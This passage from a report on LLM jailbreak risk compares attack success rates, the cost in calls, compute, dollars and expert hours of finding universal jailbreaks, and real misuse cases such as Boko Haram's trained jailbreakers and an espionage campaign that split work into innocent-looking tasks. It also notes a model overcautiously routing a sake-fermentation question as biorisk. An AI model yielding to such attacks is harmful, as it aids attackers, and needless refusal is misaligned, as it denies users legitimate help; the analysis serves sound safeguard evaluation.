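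Dai and Patel also isolated the effect of demonstrations, but only on open-weight models. None of these three studies tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The available figures for the newest commercial models come from tests that use other attacks or combine several kinds of attack.

### Tests of other attacks

An attacker may not need demonstrations at all. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, for FAR.AI in May. The model refused every direct request about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's own API, and each succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on every topic.

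| Attack | Average success rate | What the attacker must control | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak, copied unchanged | 100% | The user's message | About 15 minutes |
| A false claim of authority | 99.6% | The user's message and the system prompt | About 45 minutes |
| A prefilled start to the answer | 99.6% | The user's message, the system prompt and the start of the reply | About 150 minutes |

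Struppek and colleagues don't describe any of these attacks as using demonstrations, so the results don't measure in-context jailbreaks. But they show that a perfect refusal rate on direct requests is weak evidence that a model will resist attacks.

The copied jailbreak is the only one of the three that the minimal adversary in Polyakov and Kuznetsov's threat model could have used. Somebody had written it for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it publicly. It still worked on the next major version, although Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of published prompts to stop working as providers patched them. Struppek and colleagues also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. DeepSeek could add filters to its own API, but it can't patch the copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

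FAR.AI found a similar contrast in November on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) got harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests, and on up to 99.4% when they wrote the start of the model's answer themselves. This attack also contains no demonstrations, and it requires a feature that Anthropic has removed from its newer models.

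### Scores that combine several methods

Public rankings cover more recent models, but most combine many attacks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that covers 56 models and combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether models still refuse when common jailbreak techniques are used. The index also gives credit for answering harmless requests, since otherwise a model that refused everything would get the highest score.

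Artificial Analysis's index combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. This is sensible for customers choosing a model, but it makes the index a poor guide to jailbreak success. If refusals counted for two-thirds of the score, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 90. So would a model that refused 95% and answered 80%, although it would answer half as many harmful requests.

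Comparisons between open and closed models need extra care. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This reasonably reflects what a motivated attacker would face in each case. But a closed model may do better because its provider filters the traffic, even if the model is no more likely to refuse.

Combining tests of single messages with tests of longer conversations can also hide differences. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. They found that single-message tests ranked the models differently from tests that paired single messages with conversations.

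Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an AI security company, has results for some of the newest models. Two of its benchmarks measure how often a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons. The attempts include both single messages and longer conversations. The last column applies the formula for repeated attempts to the biological rate.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical, per attempt | Biological, per attempt | Independent tries for an even chance (biological) |
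|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 11 |

These rates are low, but not low enough to stop a persistent attacker if tries are roughly independent. The average request probably takes more tries than the table suggests, because some requests may never get an answer. An attacker who already knows which attacks work best would need fewer tries. The 2.9% doesn't show an improvement on GPT-5.4's 24%, because the requests, the attacks and the definition of success are all different.

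Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models whose names they can't see. In the latest, held from 16 to 27 November with 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. At 0.3%, an attacker would need 231 independent tries for an even chance of at least one success.

Competition totals for 26 models show how much success depends on the attacker. Gray Swan counted 157,308 successes in 5.7 million messages, or 2.8%. The 4,508 participants sent an average of more than 1,200 messages each. If all attackers were equally skilled, almost anyone who sent that many would succeed at least once at 2.8% per message, but only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, did. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but a difference this large probably also reflects skill.

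## What does it cost to find a jailbreak that works reliably?

A success rate doesn't show how much work each success took. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer on the first try, while another refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. In a test that allows ten tries, both have a per-request success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as many tries. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use this example to argue that researchers should measure how much effort an attack takes as well as how often it works.

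The idea comes from computer security, where a system's work factor is the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. An attacker can guess any password eventually, so a good password takes too long to be worth guessing. A provider could similarly deter many attackers by making jailbreaks expensive to find, even if it can't make them impossible. But this works only when the model's answer is worth less to the attacker than the search costs, so the same price might stop a petty fraudster but not a terrorist group.

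Each call to the target model costs money and gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. Some attacks also need a helper model to write or revise the prompts, but the attacker can run it on their own hardware, where the provider can't see it. Inventing a new method takes expert time. If the provider suspends the account, the attacker has to get another one, perhaps under another name.

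### Equal numbers of calls

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, propose giving every attack the same maximum number of calls to the target. They count calls until the first success and report the success rate for every number of calls up to the limit. They record calls to helper models separately. They give account suspension as one reason to limit calls, but don't estimate its cost.

One study tested 11 published attacks on four open-weight models and GPT-4o, with up to 100 calls for each of 200 harmful requests. Its main result is that the ranking of attacks depends on how many calls are allowed. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attack called TAP, which uses a helper model to search for prompts, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, while Best-of-N, which sends many random variations of a request, succeeded on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

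The more elaborate attacks often did no better than simple ones. A single handwritten template succeeded on 62% of requests with one call each to the same model. ReNeLLM, the attack with the best average across all five models, needed only 3.9 calls to the target per request, but it called its helper model many more times than some rivals did. That suits an attacker who fears losing an account and has a computer to run the helper model.

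Counting calls is a poor way to compare in-context jailbreaks with other attacks, because a call can be almost any length. A many-shot prompt of 70,000 tokens and a single-sentence prompt each count as one call, but on Claude Fable 5.2 the many-shot prompt costs 56 cents to send and the single sentence costs less than a tenth of a cent.

### Computation as a common unit

Ehghaghi and colleagues instead measure how much computation an attack uses. Running a model takes roughly 2 × N × L arithmetic operations, where N is its number of parameters and L is the number of tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion operations for 300 tokens. They add up the operations for the target, any helper model and the judge, then find how much computation an attack needs, on average per request, to succeed on half of the requests.

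They tested ten models with up to 8 billion parameters and allowed each attack ten steps. The table has their results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model.

| Attack | Success within ten steps | Computation to reach 50% success (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 94% | 23 |
| Rewriting by a helper model | 97% | 39 |
| Search using the model's gradients | 73% | 400 |

The gradient search's success rate was only somewhat lower than the templates', but it needed about 17 times as much computation. It also requires white-box access, which ordinary API customers don't have. They could use the attack that needed the least computation of the three.

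Safety training didn't always increase the computation an attack needed. Tulu 3, a family of open models, includes versions from successive stages of training. To succeed on half of the requests, the template attack needed 52 trillion operations after the stage in which the model imitates good answers, but only 26 trillion after the final stage. The computation needed also varied about fivefold between subjects on a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, with harassment needing the most and cybercrime the least. Polyakov and Kuznetsov found harassment the easiest subject on GPT-5.4, so the order probably depends on what each developer trained for.

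Some of this computation has little to do with how well a model resists. The gradient search needed 20 times as much computation on Qwen2.5-7B as on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each step would take about 15 times as much anyway. The judge also distorts the comparison. By the paper's formula, it accounts for about 99% of the computation in each template try on the smallest model, but a human attacker could read the answer instead.

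The method in its current form is also a poor fit for in-context jailbreaks. For the template attack, the formula counts the tokens in the target's answer but not those in the prompt, so it would miss most of the tokens the target processes in a many-shot attack. For closed models, outsiders can't do the calculation, as He and colleagues point out, because providers don't publish the figures it needs.

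### FAR.AI's prices in dollars

API charges are public, so researchers can calculate what it costs in dollars to attack a closed model. Timm and colleagues did this for FAR.AI's leaderboard in July 2026. Their 67 techniques were 23 ways to carry the harmful request, 21 additions, 17 ways to transform the text and 6 follow-up messages. They tried 1,500 of the more than 100 million possible combinations on each model, using up to 360 harmful requests split equally among five subjects. As before, a universal jailbreak is one that works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

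| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of each | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over about $14,200, if any exist | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over about $14,200, if any exist | 0 |

The average cost is the total spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so FAR.AI must have spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures cover only the random search, not the expert's time.

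A jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that works in at least one subject costs $58 on average. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates this result by describing a $58 attack that produced harmful information in every subject tested. The full report lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

None of these four models had a universal jailbreak in biology, possibly because of the providers' filters. Timm and colleagues sent the harmful requests without any attack and recorded how many the API blocked before the model generated an answer. Google's API blocked 97% to 100% of the biology requests, and Grok's blocked 81% to 83%. Neither API blocked any of the explosives requests, and both models had universal jailbreaks in that subject. Anthropic's API blocked every request in all five subjects, so the result for Claude Fable 5 may be due as much to the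 filters as to the model's own refusals.

### How the price calculation works

Dividing the total cost by the number of universal jailbreaks found is a flawed measure, because an attacker needs only one and some of the 63 may be minor variations on the same idea. The appendix to the FAR.AI report therefore estimates what an attacker would spend to find a single universal jailbreak in a given subject.

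This attacker takes combinations from the pool in random order and tries each one on eight requests. If it fails on more than half, the attacker drops it. Otherwise, the attacker extends the test to 103 requests and stops the search if at least 75% succeed. Timm and colleagues chose 103 because a sample of that size can usually distinguish a combination that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. In simplified form, the expected cost is

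price per call × calls per combination × combinations tried × redundancy factor

Suppose each call costs 5 cents and 10% of combinations pass the first test, which takes 8 calls. Those that pass need another 95 calls, so the average is 17.5 calls per combination. If 20 of the 1,000 combinations would pass both tests, the attacker has to try about 50 to find one, which costs about $44 (5 cents × 17.5 × 50). If the attacker instead ran all 103 calls on every combination, the cost would be about $258.

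The redundancy factor raises the cost when the successful combinations resemble each other. If ten successful combinations are practically identical, the factor is 10, and the formula counts them as one. The table gives the resulting estimates.

| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
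| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

These estimates are higher than the simple averages. For cyber attacks on Grok 4.5, for example, the announcement gives $24, while the appendix gives $206. Both figures are defensible, but they measure different things, so comparisons between models should use the same measure for each.

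The redundancy factor probably makes the estimates too high for the attacker that the appendix describes. If ten combinations in a pool of 1,000 work, an attacker who draws at random will find one after about 100 draws, whether or not the ten are alike. The factor makes more sense for an attacker with a different pool, which might not contain the one idea that all ten share.

Timm and colleagues also varied their assumptions about the length and strictness of the first test. The median estimate across the five subjects ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking of the models stayed the same throughout, so it is more trustworthy than any one of the prices.

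### Why no finds in 1,000 tries isn't proof of safety

A random sample can easily miss something rare. If a share r of all the combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random tries would be

(1 − r)^1,000

| Share of combinations that work | Number that work, out of 100 million | Chance of finding none in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.004% |
| 0.3% | 300,000 | 5% |
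| 0.1% | 100,000 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 90% |

The search found no combination that worked on Claude Fable 5, so it is very unlikely that 1% of them work. But even if 10,000 of them worked, a search of this size would miss them all nine times out of ten.

If n tries produce no success, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. After 1,000 failed tries, this upper limit is 0.3%, or one in 333, so an attacker who searches the same way should expect to try at least 333 combinations on average. The appendix converts this number into the $14,200 bound.

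The bound therefore depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the model. If FAR.AI had tested 10,000 combinations and found nothing, the bound would have been ten times higher for the same model. Providers can search on a much larger scale. OpenAI used over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before it made the GPT-5.6 models broadly available. At $1.50 an hour, that search would cost about $1 million, or 70 times FAR.AI's bound.

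The $14,200 figure is also a lower bound on the average cost, not on what a particular attacker will pay. Timm and colleagues write that if a jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker "will have to spend at least" that much. But if 0.3% of combinations worked, about a quarter of attackers would find one in their first 100 tries.

The $14,200 figure is hard to reconcile with the formula. The appendix gives it for all four models, although their prices per call differ. It also gives the same figure for an attacker who starts with eight requests and for one who always runs the full test, although a failed combination usually takes the first attacker 8 calls and the second 103. If nearly every combination failed early, the first attacker's bound should be about 13 times lower, around $1,100. The appendix doesn't explain these discrepancies, so $14,200 is best treated as a rough figure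 for an attacker who searches inefficiently.

### What this says about in-context jailbreaks

FAR.AI didn't report a separate price for in-context jailbreaks. One of the 67 techniques was to add invented conversation turns in which the model had already complied, but a random combination of techniques might not include them. The published charts of how much each technique helped label the techniques by number instead of name, so readers can't tell how much the invented turns contributed.

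Polyakov and Kuznetsov made 1,550 tries on GPT-5.4 to compare versions of their attack. The same number of tries on the newer GPT-6 Astra would cost roughly $93, at 6 cents per try, assuming a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer. This estimate leaves out the two researchers' time. The final attack succeeded in only 24% of tries on new requests, far below the 75% of requests that FAR.AI requires.

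FAR.AI's prices leave out labour too, because they are calculated for an attacker who already has the specialists' techniques, software and automated judges. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that for anyone without these tools, the figures are useful for comparing models but aren't absolute prices. The figures are also for finding an attack, and somebody who copies a prompt that still works pays only for the calls.

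### Hours of expert work

An attacker who has to invent a new jailbreak mainly needs expert time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second took them over seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

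The time also depends on the subject and the provider. In his talk on the same work, Davies said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The newest models from different providers took from 30 minutes to five hours. He attributed the improvements to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to models getting smarter.

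Davies called time "a pretty rough metric", and it depends heavily on who is doing the work. Seven hours of work by a team that has attacked many systems may draw on years of practice. Two single measurements also can't show how much of a 40-fold difference was luck. Still, expert hours reflect an expert's ability to study each refusal and try something new, which FAR.AI's prices miss.

In spring 2026, the institute's researchers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of expert time would cost $1,200.

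When Timm and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 at the end of June, none of their 1,500 combinations was universal in any subject. OpenAI had updated its safeguards since the institute's test, which may have made the model harder to break. But FAR.AI's test excluded any attack that learns from the model's answers, so it could have missed a jailbreak that a skilled person would find in a working day.

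## Why does it matter for deployment that no special tools are needed?

A jailbreak that anyone can type makes a deployed model more dangerous only if somebody wants the harmful answer, gets it, learns something from it that they couldn't easily have found elsewhere, and uses it before anyone stops them. Lowering the skill required directly affects only the second condition, but it can make getting the answer far easier.

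### The risk chain

We can write the conditions as a product:

extra attacks per year = T × C × S × A × (1 − D)

T is the number of people who would try to misuse the model, and C is the share of them who can carry out the jailbreak. S is the share of that group who get a usable answer. A is the share of those with an answer who can now do something they would otherwise have failed to do. D is the share whom a provider, the police or anyone else stops in time.

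The table uses invented numbers. In the first case, the jailbreak requires specialist skill that one would-be attacker in 1,000 has. In the second, one in ten can do it, so there are a hundred times as many capable attackers. The last column shows how much each link would have to change, on its own, to cancel that increase.

| Link | Specialists only | Anyone who can write a prompt | Value that cancels the increase |
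|---|---|---|---|
| People who would try (T) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share who can (C) | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share who get an answer (S) | 30% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Share whom the answer enables (A) | 2% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Share stopped in time (D) | 50% | 50% | 99.5% |
| Extra attacks per year | 0.03 | 3 | 0.03 |

The success rate is 30% in both cases, but the expected number of extra attacks rises from one every 33 years to three a year. A test that reported only the success rate would not show this hundredfold increase. Smaller reductions in several factors can together cancel it, for instance if the success rate and the value of the answer each fall tenfold.

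When an attack needs no special tools, the number of people who would try it is unlikely to fall and could well rise, because some people who wouldn't spend months learning a skill might spend an evening writing prompts.

The weakest assumption in the example is that the newcomers are as capable as the specialists. If an answer enables only 0.1% of the newcomers to carry out an attack, instead of 2%, the total is about 0.18 extra attacks a year, which is six times the original figure rather than a hundred times.

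The number of attacks also doesn't measure how much damage they do. Suppose newcomers are just as likely to succeed, but a specialist's attack does 1,000 times as much damage as a newcomer's. The hundredfold increase in attacks adds only about 10% to total damage. Whether a low skill requirement matters therefore depends heavily on the kind of harm and on who the newcomers are.

### What safety frameworks mean by a novice

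AI developers publish safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists nine developers whose policies set capability thresholds. Some of these thresholds depend on which attackers a model could help.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI says it won't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly distinguished people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science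 degree, from state weapons programmes with expert teams.

OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which is much more than a complete beginner has. The definition covers knowledge of the harmful subject but not skill at jailbreaking. A chemistry graduate who has never attacked a model may be unable to get past its safeguards but well able to use the answer. For such a person, a jailbreak that anyone can copy removes the main obstacle.

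OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks depends on the model alone. According to TechInformed, a model reaches it by developing working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or by meaningfully assisting complex, stealthy intrusions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so these definitions may change.

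A capability threshold doesn't specify which attackers the safeguards must stop. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, sketches "safeguard levels" that would rate how well a deployment withstands different kinds of attacker. The framework would cover access controls and monitoring as well as the model.

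### Whether a larger pool of attackers matters

OpenAI has publicly warned that its models' growing abilities could greatly expand the number of people able to carry out cyberattacks, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By April 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) described barriers to entry as already falling.

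Critics reply that skilled attackers cause most of the severe harm and didn't need the barriers lowered. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the likely damage. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

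This is evidence against the idea that only experts are dangerous, but it has limitations. Claude graded each attacker's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and an expert who delegates everything to an agent may not look like an expert. The researchers chose accounts they had enough detail about, all belonging to people Anthropic had caught. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their score also measures how much AI helped an attacker, not how much damage the attacker did.

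The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Its operators built software that let Claude carry out much of the intrusion without supervision, and they compromised government targets in several countries. That took considerable skill, which supports the critics. Anthropic said then that the operators had jailbroken Claude, partly by splitting the work into tasks that looked innocent on their own.

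Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It argues that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, and describes a politically motivated hacker and several financially motivated criminals who each ran campaigns against many victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have required a skilled team. But one of the most serious cases involved a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence, which targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic does not describe a jailbreak in that case.

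The larger pool of potential attackers probably matters for cybercrime, because moderately skilled people can already do expensive damage. The evidence doesn't extend to biological or chemical weapons, where newcomers face obstacles that a chatbot can't remove.

### A terrorist group that trained its own jailbreakers

The best-documented case of jailbreaks used for violence comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher, interviewed 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram and published her study in July 2026. The former members told her that both of the group's main factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to help design explosives, repair weapons and plan attacks, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Chow (2026) reported in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*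 that the use continued throughout 2024 and as late as mid-2025.

Foreign operatives, including some with links to Islamic State, taught selected commanders to use jailbreaks to get around AI models' refusals. Former members described the method as a simple cover story about why they needed the information, according to *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* from ASIS International, an association of security professionals. None of these reports mentions demonstrations in the prompt, so they aren't evidence of an in-context jailbreak, but they do show people with no background in machine learning getting harmful answers through ordinary accounts.

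The attack in this case also took considerable organisation, although such attacks supposedly need none. The trainers supplied laptops, paid subscriptions and follow-up help. The factions set up AI units of five to 20 people, and lower-ranking fighters generally had to pass their questions up to a commander or a unit member. The number of attackers grew, but the group's leaders limited that growth.

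Juelich's evidence is what former members of the group remembered, mostly about models that companies have since replaced. They described specific gains from AI, such as stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's attacks, and she doesn't claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible.

The table sets this case beside the others.

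| Case | Was a jailbreak involved? | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Boko Haram, 2023 to 2025 | Yes, taught in person | An armed group with outside trainers |
| Espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 | Yes, according to Anthropic | A suspected state-sponsored team |
| Russian-linked espionage, 2026 | None described | Apparently a state intelligence operation |
| Data theft and extortion by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters group, 2026 | None described; some of the work ran on a stolen API key | Criminals with mixed discipline |

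Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, add, without giving details, that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. None of these cases involves a lone novice with a copied prompt, the kind of attacker the minimal-adversary argument is about. Such attackers may exist and do too little damage to appear in a report that selects the most notable cases.

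### What the answer adds

Much of what a jailbroken model says is available elsewhere. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *The Jailbreak Tax* that it is often unclear whether an attacker could have got the same help from an internet search, an objection they credit to Kapoor and colleagues. In the chain, this objection is the claim that A is small. If 98% of the people who get an answer would have managed without it, or will fail even with it, the answer makes a difference for only 2%.

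The objection that the information is already online is stronger for single facts than for problems that need several rounds of advice. Search engines find documents, while a model can look at a description of what went wrong and suggest a correction. Former Boko Haram members described this kind of help when they talked about troubleshooting weapons and reviewing failed attacks. Comparing people who have a jailbroken model with similar people who have only a search engine would be a more convincing test than asking whether the information exists online.

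Open-weight models make the objection more serious because they offer the same kind of back-and-forth help. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, said in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that his organization tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. For an attacker who can use such a model, jailbreaking a closed one adds only the difference in capability between the two. That difference can still be large in subjects where the closed model is well ahead, but it shrinks when open-weight developers catch up.

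The choice of baseline can therefore decide whether a model looks dangerous. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021, before today's open-weight models existed. This keeps the standard from loosening each time somebody releases a more capable open model, but a model can also cross the threshold without giving an attacker anything they couldn't already get from a free open-weight model.

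Even a good answer may not get a novice through the physical work that follows. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, one Boko Haram faction used AI to work out how fighters could jump defensive trenches on motorcycles, as they had seen in a film. Eighteen died in training, but the faction ended up with eight who could make the jump. An organisation that will accept such losses can learn from failure, whereas a novice working alone may get only one attempt. Physical obstacles hardly matter for fraud or malicious code.

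### Whether jailbroken answers are worse

An attack might also damage the answer it extracts. Nikolić and colleagues call this loss the jailbreak tax. They couldn't easily measure it on bomb instructions, because few people can grade those, so they used questions with known answers and made models treat them as forbidden. They instructed some models to refuse mathematics or biology, trained others to refuse, and reworded some arithmetic problems to sound sinister. Then they jailbroke the models and marked the answers:

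tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / normal accuracy

The jailbroken model's accuracy counts only the questions it answered, so the tax is separate from the success rate. At the largest tax found, 92%, a model that normally gets 94% of problems right would get under 8% right. The largest losses came from an attack in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. The tax reached 26% for Claude 3.5 Haiku on the sinister arithmetic problems.

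Nikolić and colleagues also tested many-shot jailbreaking with 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations. It largely preserved accuracy, but on Llama 3.1 70B it got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions. The protection against these attacks therefore came almost entirely from refusals, rather than from the loss of accuracy that was supposed to make the attacks less useful.

Earlier researchers found no sign that larger models lost less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic revised that conclusion in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured accuracy on five sets of harmless biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at maximum length. Even when jailbroken,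 Opus 4.6 scored higher on every set than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker may therefore get better help from a jailbroken new model than from an older one that needs no jailbreak.

The two studies may disagree partly because they used different attacks as well as different models. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the question in a code, and stronger models are better at decoding. When an attack rewrites the question itself, it may remove part of the meaning, which even a more capable target can't recover.

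Zhu and colleagues probably understate how much accuracy the models would lose for an ordinary attacker. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept whichever scored best, which requires knowing the correct answers. They also used questions that the models would normally answer, assuming the results carry over to harmful ones. Most of the 28 jailbreaks wouldn't get past Anthropic's current filters, but one automated attack evaded them 92% to 100% of the time, and the models lost less than 5% of their accuracy under it.

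Their results are less clear about long prompts full of demonstrations. Jailbreaks that added more text tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. A many-shot attacker might therefore get less accurate answers, but only one of the 28 jailbreaks relied on a many-shot pattern, and the earlier study found little loss with up to 200 demonstrations.

In the worked example, a hundredfold increase in attackers far outweighs the loss of a third, or a twelfth, of the answers' value. The tax matters more in long procedures. If a model gets each of ten independent steps right 95% of the time, it gets the whole procedure right 60% of the time. A tax of 7.7% on each step lowers that to 27%. The loss may be larger on agentic tasks. A preliminary test on one such task, using a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals, found an average loss of 40%. Zhu and colleagues still advise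 developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe, even though the opposite conclusion would have benefited their employer.

### Copying a method

Sharing a jailbreak spreads the cost of finding it. If discovery costs F and each user spends c on calls, then n users pay an average of

F/n + c

If an expert spends $1,200 worth of time finding a jailbreak prompt and 1,000 people use it, the search costs $1.20 per user. Physical weapons don't spread this way, because every copy needs its own materials.

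Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that jailbreakers often publish their findings on the social network X, partly because developers' reward programmes require indefinite silence. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a person could find the components of some working attacks on the two weakest models on FAR.AI's leaderboard by searching for about fifteen minutes.

Providers patch their models against jailbreak prompts that circulate widely, which limits how useful a freely shared prompt can be. Someone who has spent weeks breaking one of the best-defended models therefore has a reason to keep the method private or sell it, as hackers do with undisclosed software flaws. Freely shared prompts are most useful against models whose providers are slow to respond and against downloaded models, which providers can't patch.

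Boko Haram's copying was slower and more durable. Its members learned from trainers and could go back to them when a system refused. Blocking one prompt does little if a trainer can supply another.

### Prompts that look ordinary, and the records they leave

A person who builds a bomb has to buy or steal materials, and sellers can report suspicious purchases, but a prompt-only attacker just buys API credit, as millions of other customers do. The prompt may not stand out either, because developers routinely send long prompts full of examples. The harmful request at the end is more revealing, but it too can resemble legitimate work. Gleave points out that writing a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence on a computer, isn't very different from writing an ordinary operating system driver.

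The problem is worse if attacks are rare, because even an accurate detector will then flag mostly harmless prompts. Suppose that one in 100,000 example-filled prompts is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Out of 10 million prompts, it will flag 99 attacks and about 100,000 harmless prompts. A provider can accept that many errors only if the consequences of a flag are mild. Gleave said that when he asked Claude Fable 5 how sake ferments, it treated the question as a biological risk and passed him to a less capable model. Being switched to a weaker model is tolerable for someone asking about sake, but much less so for a programmer at work. OpenAI accepts that no system can guarantee to prevent all cyber misuse without severely affecting defenders.

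API use does leave logs, though, which makes it riskier for the attacker than searching on a borrowed computer or running a model at home. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied show that providers use those logs, but with a delay. The median account had used Claude for 16 different attack techniques, so many attackers had received a good deal of help by the time Anthropic banned them.

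Some harm is done before anyone reads the logs. Anthropic reports that in one ShinyHunters case, an intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The account in a log also may not belong to the attacker. Attackers in the same group ran further attacks for about three weeks on an API key they had stolen from another company. Boko Haram's laptops came with software that hid their location, and its members switched accounts when one became risky. Resellers offer another way around a ban. Anthropic bars people in China from opening accounts, yet Gleave says "everyone I know in China has a Claude account".

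Logs therefore work well against a person with one account in their own name, especially if the harm takes months of physical preparation, during which suppliers and neighbours may also notice something. They are much less effective against a criminal who has stolen API keys and needs only an afternoon. The novice in the minimal-adversary argument usually belongs to the first group, which helps the defenders.

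### Moving to the weakest model

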